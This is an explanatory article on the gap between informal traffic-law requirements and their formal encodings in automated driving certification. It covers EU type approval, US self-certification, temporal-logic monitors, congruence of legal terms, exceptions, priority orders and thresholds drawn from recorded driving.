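# Gaps between informal safety requirements and their formal encodings in autonomous driving certification

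## How automated driving is certified and what a formal rule is

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. Before an ADS goes on sale, somebody has to establish that it drives safely and obeys traffic law. Legislators and regulators write these requirements in ordinary language, but engineers' automated tests, monitors and proofs need each requirement as a formula or program that a computer can evaluate on a drive. That formula or program is called an encoding of the requirement, and one requirement often has several defensible encodings.

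A car in a 50 km/h zone drifts up to 52 km/h and drops back below 50 about three seconds later. One engineer encodes the limit as "speed is at most 50 km/h at every moment". A colleague, who thinks no driver holds a speed exactly, writes "whenever speed exceeds 50 km/h, it returns to 50 or less within five seconds". The drive violates the first rule but complies with the second, and the engineers can't tell from the number on the road sign which encoding is right.

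### Routes to market

Before a new vehicle can be sold in the European Union, a public authority must assess that type of vehicle against regulations and grant permission, which is called type approval. Regulation (EU) 2018/858 governs this procedure and incorporates the vehicle regulations that countries adopt at the United Nations under a 1958 agreement, according to a legislative proposal by the European Commission (2025). In June 2026, the UN forum responsible for those regulations adopted its first rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two new texts, UN Regulation No. 185, is for type approval. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and two classes of light vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

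The other text is a Global Technical Regulation for the parties to a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States. Each party is expected to start adopting all or part of it into national law, or to give notice that it cannot, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The national versions may well differ. China's representative told the drafting body in January 2026 that the Chinese regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

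The United States has no type approval for motor vehicles. Under the self-certification procedure described in NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the manufacturer certifies that a vehicle complies with all applicable federal safety standards, and must by law use "reasonable care" when it does. The same statute requires each standard to be stated in objective terms. NHTSA has run a compliance testing programme since 1968, according to its *OVSC Mission*, and it can also investigate.

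On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few of its Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had told NHTSA that it certified those vehicles as compliant with every applicable standard. On the day service began, NHTSA opened an audit query, described in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into the process and data behind that certification. Among other things, the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own determinations that certain standards do not apply to the Cybercab. That is a dispute about what a written requirement means. Under self-certification, the manufacturer interprets the requirement before any public examination, whereas under type approval an authority can object before the vehicle is on the road.

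Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, define certification as a determination of conformity by an independent body. The American procedure does not meet that definition, although the statute calls it certification. It is safer to use the word for any procedure that ends in a formal statement that the vehicle complies.

The United States is still developing rules on how an ADS must drive, as opposed to what equipment a vehicle must carry. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. A planned NHTSA rulemaking, listed on a regulatory website of the Office of Management and Budget, would seek comment on how to assess ADS performance. The agency expects it to lead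 to tests of driving competencies that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". In July 2026 the agency opened a docket on new voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving System Guidance* (2026) lists the safety case and adherence to the laws of multiple jurisdictions among the guidance's possible chapters.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A manufacturer can submit one as evidence to an approval authority or compile one to support its own certification. Both UN texts depend on safety cases. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the global regulation, contrasts this approach with a single bright-line performance metric. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the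 safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs.

A regulation with a strict pass/fail test more or less supplies its own formula, such as "approach this obstacle at this speed and stop before contact". If a regulation calls for an argument instead, whoever makes the argument has to write many of the formulas. UN News reports that manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track testing and real-world trials. A manufacturer that offers a million simulated kilometres as evidence therefore has a program in its toolchain that checked which of those kilometres complied.

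### Why a computer has to judge the drives

Such a program is needed because certification requires so much evidence. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever et al., 2022) cites a RAND Corporation report which found that road testing would take tens of billions of miles to ensure acceptable safety across all scenarios. The paper adds that high mileage can be misleading, because repeated trips on quiet highways contribute little. Simulation is faster and cheaper, and engineers can generate rare and dangerous situations at will, though doubts remain about its realism.

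Simulation can produce too many scenarios for lawyers to review by hand. Suppose a manufacturer simulates one million short scenarios and a traffic lawyer needs five minutes to judge each against a single rule. The review would take about 83,000 hours, or more than forty working years for one lawyer. A change to the driving software could then make much of that work obsolete. Zhao and colleagues consider it an open question whether every update, major or minor, requires new tests.

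They also suggest that an authority could set an approval threshold on a simple ratio, the number of different tests verified as safe divided by the minimum number of tests that the system's operating conditions require. The numerator depends on how the safety requirement is encoded, because the encoding determines which runs count as safe. If 10,000 tests are necessary and 9,990 pass under a tolerant formula, the ratio is 0.999. If only 9,700 of the same runs pass under a stricter formula for the same requirement, the ratio is 0.97. With a threshold of 0.99, the system would be approved under the tolerant formula but not under the stricter one.

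Engineers can also evaluate an encoding without running individual tests. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the vehicle satisfies a formula in every situation the model allows. In model checking, software searches the system's possible behaviours for a violation. Theorem proving derives compliance from axioms and worst-case assumptions, while reachability analysis computes all the positions and speeds the vehicle could reach. Zhao and colleagues rate these methods higher than simulation and road tests for coverage, but lower for the realism of their models. A proof needs an exact formula from the start, so engineers must still translate the informal requirement into one.

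### From legal text to verdict

The table follows the 50 km/h limit through the translation.

| Step | The 50 km/h limit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | "No vehicle may exceed 50 km/h in a built-up area." | Engineers work from an outdated text or miss a local variation. |
| Agreed reading | The limit binds at every moment, or it leaves room for a short overshoot. | The team adopts one reading without noticing that there was a choice. |
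| Terms | "Exceed" and "built-up area" get definitions. | The lawyer and the software classify the same street differently. |
| Measurable quantities | Speed comes from wheel sensors or satellite positioning, the zone from a map or from road signs. | The signal departs from the quantity in the law, for instance when a wheel slips. |
| Formula | "Always, if the car is in the zone, its speed is at most 50 km/h." | A wrong operator, threshold or time bound changes the meaning. |
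| Monitor or proof | A program checks recorded drives, or a proof covers every behaviour of a model. | The monitor misses a peak between two samples, or the modelled car brakes better than the real one. |
| Verdict | Satisfied, violated or undecided. | Someone takes "satisfied" to mean "lawful". |

A reading is one defensible interpretation of a requirement, and each reading gives its own encoding. The step from readings to terms raises the problem of congruence, which means that the legal expert's interpretation of every shared term must match the system's. An error early in the table can carry through the rest unnoticed. For example, a monitor can correctly check a formula that uses the wrong definition of a built-up area.

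Turning legal terms into measurable quantities introduces numbers that the legal text may not contain. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) describes how Esterle and colleagues formalised German rules for roads such as motorways. They first wrote formulas using abstract statements such as "vehicle i accelerates". To evaluate the formulas on real trajectories, they replaced each statement with a condition on measured values, such as "vehicle i accelerates at more than a certain limit". Somebody must choose that limit. A limit near zero would count slight variations in speed as accelerating, while a high limit could exclude a driver who gains speed steadily.

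Some legal terms require a calculation as well as a threshold. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, specifies how an automated vehicle must set priorities when damage is unavoidable. Zhao and colleagues point out that applying this provision requires formally determining whether a collision can still be avoided, which depends on assumptions about the vehicle's brakes, its steering and the road.

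Some traffic rules have already been turned into formal specifications. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) lists formal versions of German motorway rules, of right-of-way rules at urban intersections and of parts of a highway code. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues wrote that moving from written standards to formal specifications that tools could check was not possible. They meant technical standards for autonomous systems in general, and for traffic rules their claim now looks too pessimistic. The 2025 paper also describes a procedure by McLachlan and colleagues that rewrites legal text as structured English, then as Boolean logic, and draws the result as a "Lawmap" meant to be understood by lawyers as well as engineers. But Manas, Keser and Knoll still consider encoding an entire traffic code arduous, and researchers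 often start with a subset such as motorway driving. Most existing encodings therefore cover only fragments of traffic law, each with its own definitions and thresholds.

### The logic in outline

Most of these encodings use temporal logic, a formal language with operators for time. A formula applies to a trace, which is a record of speed, position and other signals over time. The smallest parts of a formula are predicates. A predicate is a condition on measured quantities, such as "speed is at most 50 km/h", that is either true or false at each instant.

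Operators combine predicates into rules. "Always p" is true if p holds at every instant of the trace. "Eventually within T seconds p" is true at a given instant if p holds at that instant or within the next T seconds. "If p then q" is false only at an instant where p holds and q does not. "Until" expresses rules such as Mehdipour and colleagues' example that whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until she reaches the pavement.

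An if-then rule counts as satisfied on any trace where its condition never arises, so a trace with no pedestrian satisfies the pedestrian rule. A million such traces would all count as compliant but give no information about how the car treats pedestrians. Interpreting a compliance rate therefore requires knowing how often the rule's condition occurred.

Temporal logics differ in how they treat time and quantity. In linear temporal logic (LTL), the oldest of those in common use for driving, only the order of events matters, so the pedestrian rule sets no deadline. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time bounds, as in "slow down and come to a complete stop within five seconds". Signal temporal logic (STL) adds real-valued signals, which makes it convenient for speeds and distances. Mehdipour and colleagues write the speed limit in STL as

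G[0,T] (v(t) < v_max)

where G stands for "always", v(t) is the car's speed at time t, v_max is the limit and T is the length of the scenario. Even this short formula contains a choice. The sign is "less than" and not "at most", so a car travelling at exactly 50 km/h violates a limit of 50.

The term "safety specification" causes confusion between engineers and regulators. In formal methods it means any rule stating that some undesired thing never happens, whether or not that thing is dangerous. "Stay in lane at all times" is a safety specification in this sense, as Mehdipour and colleagues observe, but no sensible safety requirement would forbid all lane changes.

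A computer evaluates a formula from the inside out. It determines the truth of each predicate at each sample, and then applies the operators to the results. The two engineers' formulas from the opening example look like this on a trace with one sample per second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 48 | 51 | 52 | 52 | 49 |
| Speed at most 50? | yes | no | no | no | yes |
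| Margin: 50 minus speed | 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Largest margin from now to 5 s ahead | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Always, speed is at most 50" fails because three samples exceed 50. "Always, if speed exceeds 50, then eventually within five seconds speed is at most 50" succeeds because the reading of 49 km/h comes less than five seconds after each of those samples. If the last reading had been 51 instead, the verdict would be undecided, because the car would have been above the limit since second 1 and would have until second 6 to slow down, but the recording stops at second 4. A program that can report only "satisfied" or "violated" must report one of them in this case, so its programmer has made a further choice about the rule.

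STL also yields a number, the robustness, which measures by how much a trace satisfies or violates a formula. For "always, speed is at most c" the definition is

ρ = min over all t of (c − v(t))

In words: take the margin below the limit at every sample and keep the smallest. A positive result means that the trace satisfies the formula with room to spare, and a negative one that it violates it. On the trace above, the margins are 2, −1, −2, −2 and 1, so

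ρ = min(2, −1, −2, −2, 1) = −2

The drive violates the strict encoding by 2 km/h. The score depends only on the worst sample, so a car that reached 52 km/h for an instant and a car that held 52 km/h for an hour both score −2.

The other operators follow the same pattern. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in its time window instead of the smallest, because one good moment is enough. "If p then q" takes the larger of two numbers, the robustness of q and the robustness of p with its sign reversed. In the tolerant encoding this leaves the largest margin within the next five seconds, which is the last row of the table, and "always" then picks the smallest value in that row. The result is +1. One drive thus has a robustness of −2 under one encoding of the speed limit and +1 under another. (A robustness of exactly zero leaves the verdict open, since a car at 50 km/h has zero margin whether the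 formula uses "less than" or "at most".)

Manas and colleagues see robustness as an advantage for vague legal standards such as a "sufficient" distance, because it gives a degree of compliance rather than a yes or no. This is true, but the degree is relative to the formula, and someone must still decide how many metres count as sufficient before it can be measured.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

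Legislators and regulators decide whether a requirement is right, as do safety engineers for a manufacturer's own requirements. A limit of 50 km/h, for example, may be too high for a street with a school on it. Checking whether the encoding matches the requirement involves interpretation and takes both legal and engineering knowledge. Whether the vehicle satisfies the encoding is a technical question that tests, monitors and proofs can answer. The gap between informal requirements and formal encodings concerns the match between the two, and showing that the vehicle satisfies the encoding does not fix a mismatch. For example, a proof that a car never exceeds 50 km/h does not show that it obeys the current speed limit if the formula takes the limit from an outdated map.

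Fisher and colleagues describe two cars that break the speed limit, one because its software has the wrong limit stored and the other because speeding up appears to be the only way to avoid an accident. If both cars produce the same speeds, a formula that refers only to speed evaluates the same for both. Where the law excuses speeding in such an emergency, that formula does not match the legal requirement, and further testing of the car will not reveal the mismatch. When Fisher and colleagues wrote, German law did not allow drivers to exceed the limit even in a life-threatening situation, so the formula encoded the law faithfully, and any objection to the result was an objection to the law.

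## Vague terms, exceptions and priorities in traffic rules

Unlike a speed limit, the German rule on following distance contains no number. It requires drivers "generally" to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to be able to stop if that vehicle suddenly brakes. Anyone who encodes the rule must decide what distance is enough and which exceptions "generally" allows. The resulting formula may also conflict with the formula for another rule, in which case someone must decide which rule takes priority.

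### Encoding the German highway rules

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) worked through these problems for the German traffic rules that apply to highway driving, together with a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and the software company BTC Embedded Systems. *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Stierand et al., 2022) describes the work and appeared in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer.

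Lawyers first clarified the terms in the rules as far as they could. The engineers then built the encodings in two layers. The lower layer is an ontology, a structured vocabulary of things and relations such as "vehicle" and "in front of". The team assumed that a car's perception system can recognise everything in this layer. The upper layer defines further terms, called atoms, by combining entries from the lower one. Where a term involves time, it also uses a small formal language for durations. Each traffic rule becomes a formula over these terms. For a selection of rules, the engineers wrote monitoring programs by hand, mapped the simulator's quantities to the legal vocabulary, and ran the programs on logs of simulated traffic.

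More than 160 rules were relevant, and the team formalised 111 of them (69%). Another 26% only define terms, 4% are explanations, and the few that remain set priorities. The formalisation needed more than 600 terms, half of them observable entities and half atoms. Formalisation was incomplete for fewer than 60 atoms, less than a fifth of the total, and about half of those were vague legal concepts. Even so, only 62% of the formalised rules (about 69 of the 111) were complete, because one incomplete term makes the whole rule incomplete.

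The team created simulation scenarios for 26 rules and checked that the monitors detected both satisfaction and violation. This test covered fewer than a quarter of the encodings, and it shows only that a monitor finds a violation that somebody built into the scenario. To test whether an encoding matches the rule, a lawyer who had not seen the formula would have to judge the same scenarios.

### Congruence

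The main lesson that Westhofen and colleagues draw is that the choice of logic matters less than whether everybody means the same thing by the same word. They express this with the semiotic triangle, a model of communication by Ogden and Richards. It connects a symbol, such as the word "vehicle", with a concept, such as a machine for transportation, and with the referents of that concept, which are the actual things it covers. Formally, a triangle is

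T = (S, R, C), with C: S → 2^R

where S is a set of symbols, R a set of referents, and C a function that assigns each symbol the set of things it stands for. Two people's triangles are congruent if they have symbols in common and C₁(s) = C₂(s) for every symbol s that they share.

Suppose a lawyer's set for "vehicle" includes trams, but the engineers trained the perception software on data without any. The two sets differ, so the triangles are not congruent, and the car may follow a tram too closely while its monitor reports no violation. However, the definition of congruence compares only symbols that the lawyer and the system share. If nobody added "wet road" to the system's vocabulary, the triangles can be congruent even though the encoding ignores rain.

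Congruence depends on many people interpreting a rule the same way. A requirements engineer interprets what the lawyer wrote, a programmer interprets what the requirements engineer wrote, and test designers and certification authorities bring their own understanding. Westhofen and colleagues propose starting from a small set of symbols on which everyone agrees and defining all others from these. If "distance to", "preceding" and "vehicle" mean the same to everyone, so does "distance to preceding vehicle". They do not expect perfect congruence for traffic rules, and aim only for a legal expert to agree as often as possible when the system judges a scenario lawful. They also assume that lawyers agree among themselves, which is not always true.

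The paper lists six challenges, including alignment and observability. Alignment means getting lawyers, logicians and engineers to agree on each definition, which is harder when a whole supply chain is involved. Observability concerns where to stop defining terms. The team assumed that a car can recognise a "vehicle" without further definition, but someone must either justify that assumption or ask the lawyers to define "machine" and "transportation" as well.

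A term is vague if there are cases in which nobody can determine whether it applies, even with complete information. Uncertainty, by contrast, means that information is missing. Westhofen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty, using stopping distance as an example. The uncertainty is ontological if the engineers left weather out of the formula, epistemic if the rain sensor gives unreliable information about the weather, and aleatoric if the car has only a probability distribution for the friction of the road. Better sensors can reduce the epistemic uncertainty in this example, but they don't clarify what a vague term such as "generally" means.

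The challenge of interrelations involves both words and rules. "Distance" can be spatial, temporal or social, and a lawyer has to confirm that the spatial sense applies. Rules can contradict or override each other. Traceability, the last challenge, means keeping a record of every definition and its origin. If a test shows the car driving too close to a tram, the record should make it possible to trace the problem to training data that contained no trams.

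### Paired encodings and the gap between them

Since nobody can list every exception behind "generally", the DLR team did not try to define it completely. They gave it two partial definitions. The necessary version holds in every situation where the general rule applies, and possibly in some others. The sufficient version holds only where the general rule certainly applies. In the paper's example they are:

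- generally_n: neither vehicle belongs to a convoy
- generally_s: neither vehicle belongs to a convoy, and the speed is above 10 m/s (36 km/h)

The speed condition removes doubtful situations such as moving off after waiting in traffic. Each version then goes into its own encoding of the distance rule:

sat = for all vehicles f₁, f₂: if preceding(f₁, f₂) and generally_n(f₁, f₂), then enough_distance(f₁, f₂)

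vio = for some vehicles f₁, f₂: preceding(f₁, f₂) and generally_s(f₁, f₂) and not enough_distance(f₁, f₂)

If sat is true, the drive complies even on a strict view of when the rule applies. If vio is true, the drive breaks the rule even on a lenient view. If neither is true, the verdict is undecided. In the table, both vehicles travel at the same speed.

| Situation | generally_n | generally_s | Enough distance? | sat | vio | Verdict |
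|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s, long gap | true | true | yes | true | false | satisfied |
| 30 m/s, short gap | true | true | no | false | true | violated |
| Convoy at 20 m/s, short gap | false | false | no | true | false | satisfied |
| Moving off at 5 m/s, short gap | true | false | no | false | false | undecided |

The violation formula above corrects the one printed in the paper, where the condition generally_s appears twice and the distance does not appear at all. Under the printed formula, a car violates the rule whenever it follows another at more than 36 km/h outside a convoy. A car 200 metres behind another at 30 m/s would then satisfy both sat and vio, which is impossible for a sound pair. The repeated condition is almost certainly a misprint for "not enough distance", which fits both the paper's text and the formula's purpose.

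The same kind of check catches modelling errors, because the sufficient version must always imply the necessary one. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of an engineer who forgets the convoy exception and writes generally_s as only "speed above 10 m/s". In the table's convoy, generally_s would then be true and generally_n false, so the drive would again count as both satisfying and violating the rule. A solver can search for such contradictions automatically, before anyone runs a simulation.

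A full pair would also need a cautious and a lenient version of "enough distance", which depends on assumptions about braking and reaction time. More partial definitions leave more cases undecided. Suppose 940 of 1,000 simulated runs satisfy sat, 10 satisfy vio and 50 satisfy neither. The compliance rate is 94% if undecided runs count as failures and 99% if they count as passes. A single formula would have produced one rate without showing that 50 runs need legal interpretation.

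### Dutch traffic law and three designs

Prakken (2017), in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, found that Dutch traffic rules are mostly more precise than rules that rely on open words like "generally". Because people have to coordinate quickly on the road, the rules are concrete and hardly ever depend on a driver's state of mind. But Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act broadly forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. It covers dangerous driving that no specific rule forbids. It also creates an implicit exception to every specific rule in the lower-ranking traffic regulations, overriding the rule whenever following it would cause danger.

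A cautious encoding can also lead a car to violate Article 5. Prakken recalls a Google car that Californian police stopped for driving too slowly. Google had capped its speed at 25 mph for safety, and it was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue of traffic behind it. Under the robustness measure for a speed limit, this car complies with a margin of 11 mph. The police nevertheless considered it in breach of a rule against impeding traffic, and Prakken judges that it would have violated Article 5 in the Netherlands.

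Several terms in the detailed Dutch regulations are open-textured, meaning that no definition settles in advance how they apply. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", which Prakken takes to mean as far as is reasonable in the traffic, not as far as is physically possible. They must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to stop reasonably. Other rules, such as the duty to give way to people who walk with difficulty, are clear to humans but require recognition and judgement from a machine.

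Dutch law resolves most conflicts between traffic rules. Traffic signs take priority over general rules, temporary signs over permanent ones, and a police officer's instructions over both. If two speed limits conflict, the lower one applies. Two general legal principles resolve many of the remaining conflicts: a higher law overrides a lower one, and a specific rule overrides a general one. But the regulations did not settle whether a driver who is turning or changing lanes must give way even to traffic that would otherwise have to yield. The Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2002 that the duty to give way during such manoeuvres comes first, a priority that an engineer encoding only the statutes would have missed.

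Dutch liability law also requires drivers to use common sense. The owner of a motor vehicle is liable for injuring a cyclist or pedestrian unless the accident was due to force majeure, which courts seldom accept. Drivers must therefore anticipate other people's mistakes, and which mistakes they should expect depends on the place. In one case, a court remarked that cyclists without lights are not unusual in a city like Amsterdam.

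Prakken considers three designs for a law-abiding vehicle. Under regimentation, engineers build the car so that unlawful behaviour cannot occur, and verify this beforehand. Under the reasoning approach, the car itself works out what the law requires while driving. Under the training approach, it learns lawful behaviour from many examples. The features of Dutch law affect them differently:

| Feature of the law | Regimentation | Reasoning | Training |
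|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions and conflicts | Engineers must resolve the priorities in advance. | Existing logics can apply rules and priorities on the road. | The car has no explicit priorities, so testers need a separate model of the law. |
| Open-textured terms | A fixed behaviour or test condition can stand in for the term. | Logic does not interpret the term, and Dutch case law is too sparse and varied to reason from. | Court cases can supply test situations. |
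| Common sense | Engineers cannot foresee every situation. | The car recognises only exceptions that someone has programmed. | Practice may supply some of it, without a guarantee. |

All three designs need a formal version of traffic law, even if the car never uses it directly, because the lawfulness of a manoeuvre usually depends on several rules and their priorities together. For open-textured terms, Prakken advises that a designer needs only a policy that ensures compliance, not the full legal meaning of the term. The DLR team's sat formula follows the same idea. It suits a manufacturer that wants to be sure of complying, but an authority that wants to prove a violation needs the other formula in the pair.

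### Writing exceptions into an encoding

The most direct method puts each exception into the condition of the rule. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, separate a rule into a premise and a conclusion, collect the exceptions, and add the negation of each one to the premise. The German duty to keep right becomes roughly:

always (not dense traffic on several lanes, and not on a multi-lane urban road, and not outside town with three or more lanes ⇒ keep right)

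Each exception introduces terms that need their own definitions. Esterle and colleagues define traffic as dense if at least N other vehicles are closer than r metres, but the law gives neither number. Drivers may also pass on the right in dense traffic. Suppose a car does this with four other vehicles closer than 50 metres. If r = 50, the manoeuvre is lawful with N = 4 but a violation with N = 5, although both encodings contain the same exception.

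An exception can also go into a rule's conclusion. *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Manas and Paschke, 2023) starts from the rule that a car at a red light must stop before the line. It then adds an alternative, so that either the car stops before the line, or there is a priority vehicle behind it and it crosses the line. The paper distinguishes an exception, where the rule does not apply or another rule overrides it, from a violation, where the driver breaks a rule that does apply.

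The two placements can give different verdicts. If "no ambulance behind" is part of the premise, the rule stops applying when an ambulance arrives, and this formula then allows the car to do anything. If the alternative is in the conclusion, the car must either stand before the line or cross it. A car that has stopped two metres short of the line and rolls forward to let an ambulance through is briefly neither stationary nor on the line. If the predicate for crossing is true only while the car is over the line, the car violates the second formula during those two metres.

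Long lists of exceptions are hard to maintain, and they no longer resemble the legal text. Defeasible rules avoid this. A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule defeats it, so the encoder can keep each article as a separate rule and state the priorities separately. Prakken's example uses three Dutch articles:

- Article 3: on a public road, the driver must keep to the rightmost lane.
- Article 13: in a motorway traffic jam, the driver need not keep to the rightmost lane.
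- Article 82: if an authorised official indicates X, the driver must do X.

Article 13 overrides Article 3 because it is more specific, and Article 82 overrides both because another article gives it priority. If the legislature adds an exception, the encoder adds a rule and a priority and leaves the rest of the encoding unchanged. In the volume edited by Borges and colleagues, Bhuiyan, Governatori and others apply a logic of this type to the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. They extract the terms by hand, mark each rule as an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, identify its if-then structure, and then write the formula.

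But a monitor or test needs a definite condition, so Prakken suggests writing the defeasible version first and having a program translate it into rules with explicit exception clauses. For Article 3, the translation ends by stating that an exception exists if and only if there is a motorway traffic jam, an official directs the driver elsewhere, or another listed case holds. This is a strong assumption, because it makes every exception that nobody thought of a violation, whereas the paired encodings would leave some of those cases undecided.

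Sartor and Wyner (2025), in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, accept that no list of exceptions to the UK Highway Code can be exhaustive, and they split the judgement between two programs. A detector, comparable to a speed camera, reports that a car crossed a red light. A validator then receives the car's account of the situation and determines whether an exception or a mitigating circumstance applies. Their rules include a general term for abnormal situations, which can be satisfied by a listed exception or by a reason that arises on the road. This resembles what police and courts do. A weakness for certification is that the vehicle under assessment supplies part of the evidence used to excuse it.

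### Conflicts and priority orders

Traffic law sometimes contains conflicting rules without setting a priority between them. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let others merge one by one (the zip rule). Esterle and colleagues point out that the traffic code does not make the zip rule an exception to the right of way, so the two contradict each other where both apply. A car that keeps going without letting another merge satisfies the formula for the right of way and violates the formula for the zip rule. No encoding of the two rules as written can give a consistent verdict, so the encoder has to supply a priority or wait for the legislature to set one.

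Developers often cannot feasibly specify in advance how to resolve every possible conflict between rules, so they have turned to general priority orders. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method the company nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that assigns a number to every possible course of events, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. The rules are ranked, but the ranking may be incomplete. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranking rule on which it does better. If "do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the double line", a car that can no longer stop before an obstacle will cross the line to avoid it.

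When the ranking is complete, the comparison works like alphabetical order. The most important rule decides, and the next one counts only if there is a tie. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use such an order to choose a manoeuvre when none satisfies every rule. In their running example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. They compare five manoeuvres by how much each violates three rules: avoid collisions, make progress and stay in lane. Suppose the lane boundary is a solid line that the car may not cross. The last two columns show the ranking under their order and under one that swaps progress and lane keeping.

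| Manoeuvre | Collision | Progress | Lane | Rank, progress before lane | Rank, lane before progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Pass, get furthest, do not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Stay in lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If progress ranks first, the best manoeuvre is to cross the line, pass the obstacle and return. If lane keeping ranks first, the car should stay where it is, even though every measurement is the same under both orderings. Censi and colleagues obtain a similar reversal with lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle. The car should squeeze past inside its lane if lane keeping ranks higher, and cross the boundary if clearance does. If neither outranks the other, their rulebook leaves the two manoeuvres unranked.

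Traffic law does not necessarily support the priority order that passengers would prefer. Prakken describes a nearly identical case, passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden and there is no oncoming traffic, as illegal but socially acceptable. Ranking progress above the solid-line rule builds that social convention into the encoding. Censi and colleagues write that priorities should ideally come from nationwide regulation after public debate. Until a regulator sets them, the developer's order in effect creates an exception that the legislature did not write.

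Priority orders also make a verdict depend on manoeuvres the car did not carry out. An ordinary formula can be checked against one trace, but judging whether a car chose the least bad manoeuvre requires comparing it with the alternatives. A recording of the drive contains only the manoeuvre the car carried out, so an assessor would have to reconstruct the others and decide which of them the car could have performed. Halder and colleagues want a safety operator or an automatic verification system to approve intentional violations, with a collision-free emergency manoeuvre as the fallback.

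Strict ranking is also very sensitive to small differences. Halder and colleagues compare two manoeuvres with violations of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), listing the more important rule first. The first manoeuvre ranks higher because its violation of that rule is 0.001 smaller, although it does far worse on the other rule. They therefore sort violations into intervals and treat all values within one interval as equal. If 3.005 and 3.006 fall into the same interval, the less important rule decides and the second manoeuvre can win. If a boundary separates them, the first still wins, so the result depends on another number that traffic law does not specify.

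### Thresholds from human driving

Courts sometimes supply a number that a traffic rule leaves out. German law allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, and courts have set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h in their encoding. A Chinese driving standard recommends a difference of 15 km/h. A car that overtakes with a difference of 12 km/h therefore satisfies their encoding but not the Chinese recommendation.

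Where neither courts nor standards help, engineers can look at what drivers do. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, encoded Chinese traffic rules and took three thresholds for changing lanes from recordings of Chinese highway traffic. One rule forbids driving on the line between lanes, which every lane change briefly involves. In the recordings, cars overlapped the line for between 0.8 and 8.8 seconds, mostly for 1.5 to 3 seconds. The researchers set the limit at 6 seconds because 99.92% of the lane changes took no longer. A 3-second limit would have described typical driving equally well, but it would have made many more of the same lane changes violations.

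Another rule requires a car changing lanes not to affect vehicles driving normally in the lane it enters. Yu and colleagues looked at how hard the vehicle behind braked. Most drivers changed lanes when that vehicle was 14 to 20 metres away, and at those distances most of the vehicles behind decelerated at less than 0.35 m/s², which the researchers took as ordinary caution. They set the minimum gap at 14 metres and required a time to collision (the time until the two vehicles would touch if they kept their speeds) of more than 2.3 seconds.

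The recordings include congested stretches with slow traffic, which limits how far the 14-metre figure can be generalised. A car covers 14 metres in 1.7 seconds at 30 km/h but in only 0.4 seconds at 120 km/h. If a car moves into a gap 15 metres ahead of another while both are travelling at 120 km/h, the lane change passes with respect to the car behind, because the distance exceeds 14 metres and the cars would never collide at equal speeds. Yet Chinese law requires 100 metres between vehicles travelling at more than 100 km/h, so the same monitor, applied to the car behind, would report its driver for following too closely.

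A more basic objection is that common behaviour can be unlawful. The same recordings contain many violations of the rules on speed and following distance, which Yu and colleagues attribute to congestion. One vehicle drove at 70 km/h only 8 metres behind the next, where the law requires at least 50. If the researchers had derived the following distance from such drivers, they would have encoded the violation as the rule. They used data only where the law gives no number, which avoids contradicting the law directly. But the 14 metres came from the same population of drivers, whose idea of an acceptable gap probably reflects their habit of following too closely.

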